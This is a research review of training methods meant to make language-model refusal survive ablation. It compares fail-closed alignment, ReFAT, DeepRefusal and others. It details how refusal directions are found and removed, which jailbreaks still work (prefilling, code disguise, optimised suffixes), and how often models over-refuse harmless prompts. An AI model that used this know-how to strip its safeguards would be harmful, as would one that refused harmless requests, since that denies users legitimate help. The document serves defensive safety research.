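The difference comes from the training data. In safety training, every harmful example requires a refusal, so the error stays large until the model finds another way to refuse. In CAFT, the trainer hopes the model can learn the task without the concept. If it can, the error shrinks and there is little pressure to rebuild the concept.

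*Learning from Negative Examples* (Enkhbayar, 2025) compared ablation during and after training in a small model that had learned to write insecure code. Setting four features to zero while the model ran left the rate of insecure code at 88%, while fine-tuning with those features set to zero reduced it to 0%. Enkhbayar attributes the 88% result to redundant circuits. The paper describes no control run with the same fine-tuning but without ablation, so the training data alone may explain the drop to 0%.

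Other work uses CAFT against emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, also behaves badly on unrelated ones. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) notes that CAFT offers a better trade-off than stopping training early, but requires interpretability work for each model. A related technique, preventive steering, steers the model toward the unwanted trait during training. According to *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025), this prevents gradient updates in that direction.

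Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, penalised a model for strengthening features that controlled emergent misalignment. This reduced the misalignment by up to 95%, but it returned with prolonged fine-tuning, and their evidence is consistent with the model using other features or layers. The penalty did not remove the original features, but the result suggests that training can bypass a constraint on a language model's internal features.

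### Three possible outcomes

The gradient argument predicts that training will find another way to refuse, but not how the new way relates to the old. Let A be the old pathway and B the new one, and let the model refuse when their combined output reaches 2, as in the toy model from the first section.

If the old weights stay frozen and nothing else disturbs them, B becomes a backup beside the old mechanism, A. On harmful requests, A still contributes 3 and B adds another 3. The contributions also add up on harmless requests that look dangerous. If each pathway contributes 1.2 on such a request, the model would comply with either pathway alone but refuses with both, because the total is 2.4.

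This may help explain why Xie and colleagues found that over-refusal in Llama-3-8B rose from 20% at *p* = 0 to 28.5% at *p* = 0.5 and 49.5% at *p* = 1. At *p* = 1 the direction is absent throughout training, so the model never trains on harmless requests with both pathways active. Fail-closed alignment applies its KL term to the intact model, which should correct the problem.

However, fail-closed alignment never trains on harmful requests while A and B are both available, so its loss doesn't determine whether B contributes or stays inactive when A is working.

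**Relocation.** B may take over while A falls idle. Training with A removed doesn't push the model to either destroy or preserve A. As the weights that feed A change to support B, A can lose its signal without increasing the loss. The model would then withstand removal of the old direction but have a single weak point elsewhere.

**Several refusal directions with one detector.** A and B may depend on the same earlier computation that detects harm. One reason to expect this is that, in the formula for Δ*W*, each weight changes in proportion to the activation that feeds it. If one neuron has an activation of 1 on harmful requests and another has 0.1, and both are zero on harmless ones, the first neuron's output weight changes ten times as much. Its contribution is the weight times the activation, so the contribution grows 100 times as fast. Training therefore favours connecting an existing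 detector to a new output over building another detector.

The result depends largely on what the removed direction represents. If the model uses it to recognise harm, removing it at every layer could force the model to recognise harm in another way, as Yu and colleagues hope. If the model uses it only to decide whether to refuse, its harm detector stays intact and the replacement refusal mechanism can rely on it. Fel and colleagues cite evidence that models encode harmfulness separately from refusal, which makes it more likely that the original and replacement mechanisms share a detector.

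### How to tell them apart

Removing the old direction cannot distinguish these outcomes because the model keeps refusing in all of them. The table shows the expected results of further tests, assuming an active pathway contributes 3 and nothing compensates within the forward pass.

| Outcome | A and B in the intact model | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Silence the detector feeding A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
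| Backup with its own detector | 3 and 3 | refuses | refuses | complies | refuses |
| Relocation | 0 and 3 | refuses | complies | complies | refuses, unless B uses the same detector |
| Shared detector | 3 and 3 | refuses | refuses | complies | complies |

Removing B alone identifies relocation, but the experimenter has to isolate B first, and computing a new difference in means on the trained model is not enough to do that. If A and B write along perpendicular directions, and the activation along each rises by 3 on harmful requests, the difference in means points midway between them. Removing it takes away both increases, so a model with two working pathways would appear to have only one.

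In DeepRefusal, for example, removing the original refusal direction from the Llama-3-8B trained at *p* = 0.3 led it to give harmful answers to 11.1% of requests, while removing the trained model's own refusal direction raised that to 73.5%. This could mean either that refusal had relocated or that the new direction combined two active pathways. To find out, an experimenter could remove only the part of the new direction that is orthogonal to the original one.

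Even then, the remainder may not contain all of B. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) ablated the direction used by a probe and found that a newly trained probe recovered the original accuracy in every case tested. Jiang therefore recommends repeatedly training a probe and removing what it finds, then comparing the damage with the damage from removing random subspaces of the same size. This method covers only information that a linear probe can read, so it could still miss a nonlinear backup.

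Checking whether A and B share a detector requires a different test. An experimenter could disable A and record which disguised harmful requests get past B, then disable B and record which get past A. If each pathway misses 10% of the requests and their errors are unrelated, only about 1% should get past both. The full 10% would get past both if they share a detector that fails on the same requests each time.

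## Do the trained models contain independent backups?

After fail-closed alignment, Llama3-8B keeps refusing when researchers remove all ten refusal directions found during training, so something else in the model can produce refusals. A small model trained with ReFAT keeps refusing when they remove one direction, but not when they remove nine. Neither result shows that the remaining parts are independent, because they may all rely on the same detection of harm. Some models trained without ablation also keep refusing after a refusal direction is removed, and a few of these have no backup.

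### Removing and adding the ten directions

Coalson and Hong ran their most detailed tests on Llama3-8B, the model that resisted attacks best after their training. They removed the first direction, then the first two, and so on up to all ten, and gave the model 200 harmful requests each time. The attack success rate rose from 0% to only 1%, but it climbed steadily to 97% in the variant whose training removed only the newest direction.

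The 1% figure is weaker evidence of backups than it looks. Whatever still produces refusals after all ten directions are removed lies outside them, but the test does not show whether the ten could sustain refusal without that other source. Later rounds of training also rewarded the model for refusing with the earlier directions removed, so it had been trained for this kind of test.

Because the training removes the directions only on harmful requests, a model could also learn the shortcut of refusing whenever its components along them are exactly zero. This shortcut requires harmless requests to have components away from zero, which Yu and colleagues found along the refusal directions of the original Llama-3-8B. An experimenter could test for the shortcut by removing the ten directions on harmless requests and seeing whether the model refuses those too. Coalson and Hong describe the removal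 test only for harmful requests.

They also tried the reverse, adding one direction at a time to the activations on 200 harmless prompts. Five of the ten directions lowered the share of prompts the model complied with below 80%, and three lowered it below 10%. Several directions can therefore trigger refusal on their own. But the variant gave similar results, with five directions lowering compliance below 80% and one lowering it below 10%, and removing all ten directions together eliminated almost all its refusals.

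If adding a direction causes a refusal, that therefore shows that later layers respond to the direction, but not whether the model is redundant or fragile. In the toy model from the first section, raising pathway A by 3 on a harmless request causes a refusal in every arrangement, including the one where losing either pathway ends refusal.

It does help rule out relocation, in which a new pathway takes over and the old one falls idle. Coalson and Hong repeated the test on the final versions of three models, since a direction found in an early round might have stopped working by the end. Five of the ten directions in Llama3-8B, six in Gemma2-2B and four in Gemma2-9B still pushed compliance below 80% on their own. In each model, seven or eight directions were also significantly more active on harmful requests than on harmless ones. Many of the old directions therefore still carry a signal, and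 later layers still respond to some of them. Showing that this signal is enough for refusal would require finding the newest mechanism and disabling it while leaving the ten directions in place.

### One new direction against ten old ones

A harder test is to search the finished model for a refusal direction and remove that one. Coalson and Hong ran this test on their own models and on four other defences. One of the four, DeepRefusal, is ablation-based, but the other three do not remove a chosen feature. Embedding-space adversarial training adds damaging perturbations to the vectors that represent the input tokens, and latent adversarial training adds them to activations deeper in the network. Augmented refusal training uses examples in which a reply begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal.

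Each cell gives two attack success rates in percent. The first is after removing the difference-in-means direction, and the second is after removing a direction found by gradient search. Before any of this training, the rates ranged from 44% to 93%.

| Model | Fail-closed | DeepRefusal | Embedding-space adversarial | Latent adversarial | Augmented refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 1.5 / 0.0 | 1.0 / 2.5 | 0.0 / 3.5 | 7.0 / 3.0 | 1.0 / 6.5 |
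| Llama3-8B | 0.0 / 17.0 | 16.0 / 37.5 | 0.0 / 13.5 | 51.5 / 23.5 | 2.0 / 16.0 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.0 / 1.5 | 0.0 / 22.0 | 0.5 / 1.0 | 56.5 / 37.0 | 1.5 / 4.5 |
| Gemma2-9B | 0.0 / 0.0 | 9.0 / 6.5 | 0.0 / 25.0 | 0.0 / 0.5 | 42.5 / 22.5 |

In the fail-closed Llama3-8B, the attack success rate was 17% after ablating one new direction, compared with 1% after ablating all ten old ones together. The 1% therefore overstates how well the model withstands ablations it was not trained on. In the other three fail-closed models, the rate stayed at or below 1.5% when either new direction was ablated.

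These low rates are good evidence that refusal did not move to a single linear direction. If it had, the search should have found that direction, and removing it should have ended most refusals. When two pathways are active at the same layer, the difference in means points between them, so removing it should weaken both. Removing it ended almost no refusals in these models, so they must also use signals that this direction does not capture. Those signals could be linear directions at other layers, or a nonlinear code that leaves the averages unchanged.

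A decisive test for backups would remove the old directions and a new one at the same time, then search again. Coalson and Hong removed the two sets only separately, and a model with two working pathways should stay safe after either removal.

DeepRefusal gave less consistent protection. Llama3-8B gave harmful answers to 37.5% of requests when the direction found by gradient search was ablated, and to 16% when the difference-in-means direction was ablated. Because ablating the gradient-search direction removed only some refusals, training had neither moved refusal entirely to that direction nor created a complete backup for it.

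The table also contains the clearest evidence against the idea that refusal survives because of ablation in training. Averaged over both removals, embedding-space adversarial training did slightly better than fail-closed alignment on Llama3-8B (6.8% against 8.5%) and equally well on Gemma2-2B (0.8% for both). Fail-closed alignment was more consistent across models, averaging 2.5% over all four, compared with 5.5% for embedding-space adversarial training, the next best.

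Small differences between single trained models deserve little weight. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) examines twelve models, made by running the same final training on three base models with four random seeds each. No combination of layer and token position gave a valid refusal direction in all twelve, and the best combination gave one in only five. If chance can change the refusal direction that much, it could also account for the gap between 6.8% and 8.5%.

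Coalson and Hong also give an example of a model that depends on a single pathway. After augmented refusal training, one obfuscation attack still succeeded against Gemma2-9B 82% of the time. The attack cut activation along the refusal direction by 96.4%. When they restored that component during generation, the success rate fell to 0%, while adding a random vector of the same length left it at 80%. The same method could test whether the old directions in a fail-closed model work as backups. Researchers would suppress everything else that drives refusal, restore one direction, and check whether refusal returns.

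### Removing neurons and attention heads

Besides directions, Coalson and Hong looked for "safety neurons", which matter on harmful prompts but not on benign ones. They scored each weight's importance by multiplying its size by the typical size of its input, then removed the neurons selected under many cut-offs.

In three of the four original models, this raised the attack success rate to at least 85% with less than an 8% drop in accuracy on general benchmarks. After fail-closed alignment, the models lost about 19% of their accuracy before the rate first passed 85%. Llama3-8B was already the most robust. Its attack success rate reached 88% after a 13% drop in accuracy before the training, but only 78% after a drop of nearly 25% once trained.

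Coalson and Hong interpret this as greater redundancy among neurons. The same curves would appear if refusal had become entangled with general ability, so that removing one damaged the other. Their scoring adds to the uncertainty because it counted any reply without a typical refusal opening as a successful attack, so nonsense from a badly damaged model would count as compliance.

Huang and colleagues repeated their head-removal test on the models trained with attention head dropout, recomputing the refusal direction for each one. The rate of harmful answers rose much more gradually than before training as they removed heads. They stopped at 200 heads, where outputs break down.

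This is good evidence that no small group of heads is critical any more. But training had silenced about half the heads at random, so the test again resembles training, except that the heads are selected by rank. The ranking also uses the absolute size of each head's output along the direction, so it can select heads that reduce refusal, and removing those would make the model more likely to refuse.

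The experiment does not show whether the heads provide separate ways to refuse or all write to the same refusal direction. Huang and colleagues did not report removing that direction from the trained models.

### How many directions does it take?

*Does Representation Matching Make Refusal Harder to Ablate?* (Merchan, Mody and Vogelstein, 2026), a controlled study, comes closer to the decisive test for ReFAT. The researchers removed a refusal direction from versions of Llama-3.2-1B, searched each weakened model for another, and removed that too, repeating the process with all earlier directions still removed. They searched again after each removal because a backup that is dormant in the intact model may show up only once the main pathway is gone.

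They tested up to 20 directions on 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. They counted how many directions had to be removed before the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the refusal rate on harmful prompts fell below 30%. One ReFAT model was trained for one epoch (one pass through the data) and another for three.

| Model | Refuses harmful prompts | Refuses harmless prompts | Removals needed |
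|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 98.2% | 7.8% | 4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 98.6% | 6.2% | 5 |
| ReFAT, one epoch | 100% | 23.8% | 9 |
| ReFAT, three epochs | 100% | 21.2% | 12 |
| Mean matching with distillation | 95.2% | 3.6% | 11 |
| Mean matching alone | 92.6% | 13.8% | more than 20 |

(The refusal rates are from before any removal. Mean matching is a different kind of training, discussed below.)

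ReFAT roughly doubled or tripled the number of directions that had to be removed. On a second set of prompts, the one-epoch model still refused 96.2% of harmful requests after losing one direction, compared with 32.0% for the model without ReFAT training, so training did not simply move refusal to the first direction the search finds. Refusal in the ReFAT model is redundant by the definition used here, because it still works after losing a part.

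However, ReFAT also made the model refuse about three times as many harmless prompts, and if a model refuses more readily, an experimenter may have to remove more directions even if it has no new mechanism. Suppose seven directions each add 0.5 to the refusal score of a harmful request, for a total of 3.5, and the model refuses at 2 or above. Removing four leaves 1.5, so the model complies. If training only lowers the threshold to 0.5, the experimenter has to remove all seven. The model would also start to refuse a harmless request that scores 1.2.

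A smaller experiment in the same study helps separate these effects. Merchan and colleagues trained four models on the same data, with or without ReFAT's removal of directions and with or without distillation, here a penalty for differing from the original model's output. The figures are for refusals after one direction was removed.

| Training | Refuses harmful prompts | Refuses harmless prompts |
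|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 98.0% | 20.2% |
| With ablation | 87.8% | 20.4% |
| With distillation | 50.0% | 7.6% |
| With both | 77.6% | 0.6% |

Without distillation, ablation during training did not help, and the ordinary model held up best after the removal. With distillation, ablation raised refusal of harmful prompts from 50.0% to 77.6% and almost eliminated refusal of harmless ones. A lower threshold for refusing cannot explain this result, because it would not reduce refusal of harmless prompts. This is the study's best evidence that ablation itself changed how refusal works, but it comes from only one training run per condition. The model trained with both ablation and distillation also lost 3.7 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

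Removing the directions that the search had found in the one-epoch ReFAT model also reduced refusal on prompts from other sources. Refusal of harmful prompts fell from 98.0% to 27.4% with four directions removed, and to 3.8% with twenty removed. So most of the model's refusals depend on a limited set of linear directions. The fail-closed Llama3-8B, by contrast, still refused after losing ten directions, but nobody has applied this repeated search to a fail-closed model. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, ReFAT raised the number of directions only from two to four, and the model refused 38.2% of harmless prompts.

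Merchan and colleagues also replaced the step-by-step search with an optimiser that chose 1, 4, 8 or 16 directions at once. The one-epoch ReFAT model refused more than 30% of harmful prompts regardless of how many directions were removed. Its refusal rate was 60.0% with one direction removed and 75.8% with 16 removed.

Such an attack can be stronger than this, because the step-by-step search had already found nine directions that worked better. The optimiser was set only to lower the probability that a reply would begin with "I", as the model's refusals usually do, and it did this about as well as on the untouched model. The ReFAT model presumably refused with other opening words. It may have gained a second way to phrase a refusal, but that does not require a separate detector of harm or a separate decision to refuse.

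### A signal that moves to late layers

A high number of removals can be misleading, as mean matching with distillation shows. This method penalises the difference between the average activations on harmful and harmless prompts, uses distillation to keep the model's answers close to the original's, and removes nothing during training. The resulting model still needed eleven removals, nearly as many as the three-epoch ReFAT model, but did not have that model's extra refusals of harmless prompts.

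The search had drawn its candidate directions only from the first 80% of the layers, a rule Merchan and colleagues took from the code Arditi and colleagues released. When they allowed candidates from every layer, the number of directions fell from eleven to three. The second and third came from layers 14 and 15, the last two of the model's 16 layers (numbered from 0).

Eleven independent backups would not fail after three removals. The result is easier to explain if training moved the refusal signal to late layers, which the first search could not cover. That search then had to remove many less important directions before refusal fell, which made relocation look like redundancy.

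The comparison with the untouched model is less reliable. That model met the criterion after four removals under the narrower search, but did not meet it within 20 under the wider one. A perfect search could not do worse with more candidates, but this method picks the direction that looks best at each step, so an early choice can lead it away from a better combination. The drop from eleven removals to three still shows that the first count was too high for the mean-matching model, but it does not show that this model is weaker than the untouched one.

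Merchan and colleagues did not repeat the wider search for ReFAT, so the ReFAT counts of nine and twelve could also be too high. Refusal has some opportunity to relocate during ReFAT because the training does not keep old directions removed.

### Other training that spreads or concentrates refusal

Not every disturbance of a model's activations during training appears to spread refusal out. Latent adversarial training disturbs activations, but in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) found that it did something closer to the opposite in Llama-2-7B, contrary to what they expected.

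They took the differences in activation between 100 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions and measured how much of the variation lay along each of several perpendicular axes. In the model with latent adversarial training, the first two axes accounted for about 54% and 20% of the variation, compared with 49% and 5% in the original model. The variation thus became more concentrated in the first two axes, mostly because the second axis's share grew. However, a large share of the variation does not prove that an axis controls refusal.

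Abbas and colleagues then removed each model's own refusal direction. Afterward, the original model refused 20.4% of harmful requests, the model with latent adversarial training refused 16.9%, and a model with embedding-space adversarial training refused 38.1%. The first two figures are too close to distinguish, so the safest conclusion is that latent adversarial training created no useful backup. Removing the layer 14 direction worked best in all three models, so there was also no sign that refusal had moved to other layers.

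Coalson and Hong's results look very different. In their Llama2-7B with latent adversarial training, removing a refusal direction produced harmful answers to at most 7% of requests. Abbas and colleagues used a version of the training that adds general perturbations at the fourth layer, while Coalson and Hong used one that chooses perturbations to push the model towards specific harmful answers. Abbas and colleagues also measured refusals rather than harmful answers. Even within Coalson and Hong's tests, latent adversarial training protected Gemma2-9B almost completely but Gemma2-2B badly. How refusal is organized in the trained model seems to depend on the perturbations and the starting model.

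Changing the wording of refusals in the training data can also spread refusal out. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, traces part of the concentration to refusals that keep starting with the same word. He measures spread by stable rank. For a matrix with singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, which give its size along each of a set of perpendicular axes, the stable rank is

(σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

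The stable rank equals 1 when every row of the matrix lies along one axis. If each row records the first word of one refusal in the training data, the stable rank is 1 divided by the frequency of the most common first word. It is 1.25 when 80% of refusals begin with "I", and 4 when refusals are split equally among four first words.

Labunets fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, to refuse 40 chemistry questions, using between 1 and 16 different opening phrases for the refusals. He compared versions that all refused about 60% of the questions. With more openings, the activations on refused questions varied in more directions, and removing a single refusal direction ended fewer refusals. He did not test removing several directions, so the experiment shows that refusal became more distributed, but not how much of the refusal mechanism the model could lose and still refuse.

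Longer refusals may have a similar effect. *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) reports that models trained on extended refusals still refused more than 90% of harmful requests after the removal, while the original models' refusal rates fell by 70 to 80 percentage points. However, the original models stayed fully coherent afterwards, and none of the trained models did. The removed direction probably overlapped with computation the model needs for ordinary text. In that case, some of the resistance comes from this overlap rather than from a backup mechanism.

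### Surviving removal without a backup

Refusal can also survive ablation because the experimenter removes the wrong thing. In *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, Truong (2026) edits a model's weights to replace the usual refusal activations with random substitutes, then adjusts the parts that read them to preserve the model's behaviour. The edit is meant to hide the existing mechanism and does not train another one. After an attempt to remove the refusal direction, Gemma-2-9B refused 14.7 points more often with the edit than without it, and Llama-3-8B refused 2.2 points more often. The effect is modest, and Gemma's rate of harmful output stayed about the same, but it shows that higher refusal after attempted removal does not prove redundancy.

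Other defences act on the signal that the attacker estimates. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, describe one that adds a strong decoy for the attacker to remove. Their own method trains a model to reduce

separability = (mean on harmful − mean on harmless)² / (variance on harmful + variance on harmless)

where all four quantities refer to activations along the difference-in-means direction. If the means are 4 apart and each variance is 2, separability is 16/4 = 4. Bringing the means to within 1 of each other lowers it to 0.25, and the direction then carries little of the difference between the two groups. The model can keep refusing because other terms in the training objective preserve its answers, so refusal has to rely on some other structure. That structure could be a single mechanism that the standard search no longer finds.

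Brugere and colleagues argue that ReFAT and DeepRefusal harden a model against one estimate of the refusal direction but leave harmful and harmless activations easy to tell apart. An attacker can then estimate another usable direction from different prompts, layers or token positions. The successive removals from the ReFAT-trained Llama-3.2-1B support this argument. Brugere and colleagues also describe an attack that matches both the averages of the activations and their covariance, meaning how they vary together. It removes refusal in cases where an attack on the averages alone leaves it recoverable. Models that pass the usual test may therefore still have a weakness that it misses.

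Setting a component to zero can also fail to turn off refusal even when the model has only one refusal pathway. Suppose harmful requests average 5 along a direction, harmless ones average −4, and the model refuses whenever the component is above −1. Ablation sets the component to 0, so the model still refuses. Setting it to the harmless average of −4 would make the model comply. Yu and colleagues raise this possibility for Llama-3-8B, where harmless requests are not centred near zero. They found that harmless requests were much closer to zero in Gemma-2B, so ablation may be a fair test in that model but misleading in Llama-3-8B. Replacing the component with its harmless average would be a useful check on the low attack success rates against the trained Llama models.

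### Separate directions, possibly one detector

The removal tests cannot show whether several working refusal directions share one harm detector, because a model with a shared detector can also keep refusing after losing some of its directions.

The limited evidence is mixed. In the fail-closed Llama3-8B, prompt attacks weakened all of the first five directions, which suggests that they share a source, but by different amounts, which suggests that they share it only partly. Coalson and Hong hypothesize that learning more refusal features widens the range of concepts the model treats as harmful. They base this on examples such as a fictional scenario that got past every other defence they tested but not theirs.

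A more direct test would be to compare which disguised requests get past each direction on its own, as proposed in the previous section for pathways A and B.

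## Does the training make models more robust, and at what cost?

All four ablation-based methods sharply reduce the success of attacks that disguise a harmful request in the prompt. The main drawback is that some of the trained models refuse many more harmless requests. It is less clear that redundancy explains the protection, because some defences that remove nothing during training work almost as well.

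### Results against prompt attacks

Coalson and Hong compared fail-closed alignment with four other defences on the same five models and six types of prompt attack. The papers that introduced ReFAT, DeepRefusal and attention head dropout each used different models, attacks and judges (classifiers that decide whether an answer is harmful). The table shows average attack success rates before and after training, which for those three papers are simple means over all models and prompt attacks.

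| Method | Test | Models | Prompt attacks | Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-closed alignment | direct comparison | 5 | 6 | HarmBench classifier | 28.4% | 1.6% |
| Latent adversarial training | direct comparison | 5 | 6 | HarmBench classifier | 28.4% | 2.1% |
| DeepRefusal | direct comparison | 5 | 6 | HarmBench classifier | 28.4% | 3.3% |
| Embedding-space adversarial training | direct comparison | 5 | 6 | HarmBench classifier | 28.4% | 4.5% |
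| Augmented refusal training | direct comparison | 5 | 6 | HarmBench classifier | 28.4% | 11.1% |
| ReFAT | own paper | 3 | 4 | mean of three classifiers | 40.7% | 11.8% |
| DeepRefusal | own paper | 4 | 3 | not stated | 50.5% | 7.6% |
| Attention head dropout | own paper | 4 | 4, from three families | Llama Guard 3 | 88.7% | 2.5% |

Only the first five rows can be compared with one another. The choice of judge alone can change a result considerably. For the original Llama3-8B, Coalson and Hong counted harmful answers to 2.5% of undisguised requests, while Yu and colleagues counted 10.4% with their three judges. After ReFAT, the same model gave harmful answers to 7.6% of undisguised requests and an average of 7.8% under the four attacks, so the attacks barely raised the rate.

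Huang and colleagues report the largest drop, but they compare their trained models only with the originals. Some of the improvement may come from extra fine-tuning on refusals. They could have checked this by training on the same data with every attention head active.

In the direct comparison, fail-closed alignment had a significantly lower average attack success rate than every other defence except latent adversarial training. Those two differed by 0.44 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.051), and latent adversarial training did better on two of the five models, Gemma2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B. Augmented refusal training had a poor average mostly because of Gemma2-9B, where attacks succeeded 39.6% of the time, compared with an average of 4.0% on the other four models.

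The significance test accounts for random variation in the choice of prompts but not in training, and each method produced only one model per starting point. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* reports that models trained with the same recipe can fail against different attacks. Coalson and Hong also used five of the six attack types, on separate prompts, to choose which round's model to keep. This may have given their method a small advantage.

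Fail-closed alignment outperformed the other defences most clearly against an attack in which another model repeatedly rewrites the request. The attack succeeded at most 4.0% of the time on every fail-closed model, while each of the other defences had at least one model on which the attack succeeded at least 17.5% of the time.

### Where the protection fails

Average attack success rates are low, but some attacks succeed much more often. One obfuscation attack still succeeded 21.5% of the time against the fail-closed Gemma2-9B, but never against the versions trained with DeepRefusal or latent adversarial training. In the DeepRefusal paper, Xie and colleagues report a larger failure of their own method: disguising requests as code still worked 73.5% of the time on Mistral-7B, compared with at most 0.2% on their other three models. This result accounts for about four-fifths of DeepRefusal's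 7.6% average in the table.

Fail-closed alignment also gave Llama3-8B almost no protection when the attacker supplied the start of the model's answer. The attack succeeded between 83.5% and 87.5% of the time, depending on how much of the answer the attacker supplied. On Gemma2-2B, Gemma2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B, its success rate never exceeded 5.5%.

Xie and colleagues' experiments on the same model help explain this failure. They trained it on refusals, with or without ablation and with or without answers that begin harmfully. The figures are attack success rates.

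| Training | Request disguised as code | Optimised suffix | Start of answer supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals only | 58.8% | 62.0% | 82.7% |
| With harmful beginnings | 46.7% | 50.0% | 3.0% |
| With ablation | 5.2% | 50.0% | 83.7% |
| With both | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.4% |

Ablation greatly reduced the success of the code disguise but did nothing against a supplied beginning. Training on harmful beginnings had almost the opposite effect, and only the two methods combined stopped the optimised suffix, a string of text that an algorithm adds to the request. Fail-closed alignment does not train on harmful beginnings, so its failure on Llama3-8B is unsurprising. It is less clear why the other three models resisted the attack without such training.

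Persistence also helps attackers, so a model that resists almost every individual attempt may still fail against someone who can keep trying. Coalson and Hong allowed up to 7,200 random variations of each request and counted an attack as successful if any of them worked. Fail-closed alignment lowered the success rate from 98% to 14% on Llama2-7B and from 82% to 12% on Gemma2-2B. DeepRefusal lowered it to 24% on Llama2-7B and 8% on Gemma2-2B.

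Changing the language can weaken the protection too. Yu and colleagues found that some successful attacks on their ReFAT-trained Llama-3-8B made it answer in Italian or in very informal English. They suggest computing the refusal direction from more varied instructions. DeepRefusal was more robust when Xie and colleagues translated harmful requests into five languages. These attacks succeeded at most 5.9% of the time on any of their four models.

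### Refusing harmless requests

A model can resist attacks simply by refusing more often, so attack success rates are hard to interpret without a measure of over-refusal. Several of the tests use XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones. The table shows the average share of harmless prompts that the models in each test refused.

| Method | Harmless prompts | Before | After |
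|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-closed alignment | 50 from XSTest | 7.6% | 20.4% |
| Latent adversarial training | same 50 | 7.6% | 38.8% |
| DeepRefusal | same 50 | 7.6% | 40.4% |
| Augmented refusal training | same 50 | 7.6% | 41.2% |
| Embedding-space adversarial training | same 50 | 7.6% | 53.6% |
| ReFAT, own paper | 100 from XSTest | 7.1% | 8.4% |
| ReFAT on Llama-3.2-1B | 500 from WildGuardMix | 7.8% | 21.2% to 23.8% |
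| Attention head dropout | about 1,000 from OR-Bench-Hard | 52.6% | 52.2% |

Fail-closed alignment refused the fewest harmless prompts in the direct comparison, so over-refusal cannot explain its lead over the other defences. But its training data included 200 XSTest prompts that were not in the test, which may have lowered its refusal rate on this test. It refused only about 2.5% of ordinary instructions, which do not look dangerous.

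The two ReFAT results differ widely, which suggests that ReFAT can cause heavy over-refusal but does not always do so. Yu and colleagues trained on 150 XSTest examples to limit over-refusal. Merchan and colleagues used a much smaller model, updated all of its weights and drew their harmless training examples from a different dataset. Any of these differences could have contributed to the gap.

The DeepRefusal paper gives no over-refusal rates for the original models. On 200 harmless prompts, models trained with DeepRefusal refused an average of 22.4%, compared with 35.9% for models given plain refusal training on the same data. So training with ablation does not necessarily cause more over-refusal than plain refusal training.

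Greater robustness can still come with less helpfulness. On Granite-4.1-8B, fewer attacks succeeded against DeepRefusal than against fail-closed alignment (0.7% versus 1.9%), but DeepRefusal refused 62% of the XSTest prompts, while the fail-closed model refused none. The trade-off is milder when adjusting the weight λ in fail-closed alignment. Raising λ from 0 to 2 more than doubled Gemma2-2B's compliance with harmless requests, while attack success rose only from 0.1% to 1.8%.

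### Capability and computing costs

Most of the capability losses are small. Fail-closed alignment lowered average accuracy on six general benchmarks from 63.4% to 62.9%, and ReFAT changed MMLU scores by at most 0.7 points in its own paper. DeepRefusal left Llama-3-8B's MMLU score almost unchanged but lowered its school mathematics score by 3 points and its conversation score from 6.89 to 5.94 out of 10. Plain refusal training on the same data lowered the mathematics score more, so ablation probably didn't cause that drop.

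In Merchan and colleagues' four-way comparison on Llama-3.2-1B, ablation alone led the model to refuse 27.2% of harmless prompts. Adding distillation cut this to 1.6%, but MMLU fell by 3.68 points. Neither ablation nor distillation alone lowered MMLU by more than half a point, so the drop seems to come from combining them. With only one training run per condition, the result needs repeating before anyone treats the drop as a general effect of the method.

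Ablation-based training needs much less computation than methods that search for a damaging change at every step. The table shows the number of forward passes and backward passes, which compute the gradient.

| Method | Forward passes per update | Backward passes per update |
|---|---|---|
| DeepRefusal | 1 | 1 |
| ReFAT | 1.5 | 1 |
| Fail-closed alignment | about 2 | about 2 |
| Latent or embedding-space adversarial training | 11 | 11 |
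| R2D2, which searches for attack prompts during training | 2,566 | 6 |

These counts don't include the number of updates. Fail-closed alignment goes through about 9,700 examples in each of its ten rounds. DeepRefusal makes a single pass through about 6,500, which takes around 45 minutes on one A100 graphics processor. But when fail-closed alignment used a quarter of the examples per round, attack success on Gemma2-2B rose only from 1.1% to 2.2%.

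Coalson and Hong estimate that about 80% of their 5,200 hours of processor time went into generating attacks for testing and only 6% into training.

### Does redundancy cause the robustness?

The best evidence that the training makes models more robust comes from Coalson and Hong's comparison of two versions of their method on Gemma2-2B. Removing all earlier directions in each round led to one-fifth the attack success rate of removing only the newest, with similar compliance and accuracy. This fits the removal tests on Llama3-8B, where only the model trained with the full method still refused some requests after all ten directions were removed.

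But the simpler version achieved most of the improvement. The original Gemma2-2B gave harmful answers 54.8% of the time under the four attacks in this test. The full method brought that below 2%, so a rate five times higher would still be under 10%. If the simpler version lacks redundancy in this model too, redundancy explains only the last few percentage points of the reduction.

Models can also resist prompt attacks without a working backup. After latent adversarial training, prompt attacks succeeded against Llama3-8B only 2.0% of the time, but removing one refusal direction made it give harmful answers to about half of the requests. Gemma2-2B showed the same pattern, with prompt attacks succeeding 3.3% of the time.

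DeepRefusal's results at different ablation probabilities *p* support the same conclusion, with one exception. At *p* = 0.3, the code disguise succeeded only 0.8% of the time on Llama-3-8B, although removing the trained model's own refusal direction still disabled most refusals. At *p* = 0.5, the model also withstood that removal, and the optimised suffix's success rate fell from 22% to 2%. Backups may therefore help against attacks that search for a weakness in a particular model, but the two improvements could also share a cause.

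One possible common cause is a stronger refusal signal. In the toy model from the first section, the model refuses when its pathways contribute at least 2 in total. Suppose one model has a single pathway that contributes 6, and another has two that contribute 3 each. An attack that weakens every pathway by 58% leaves both models with 2.52, so both still refuse. Only an attack that eliminates one pathway would distinguish them.

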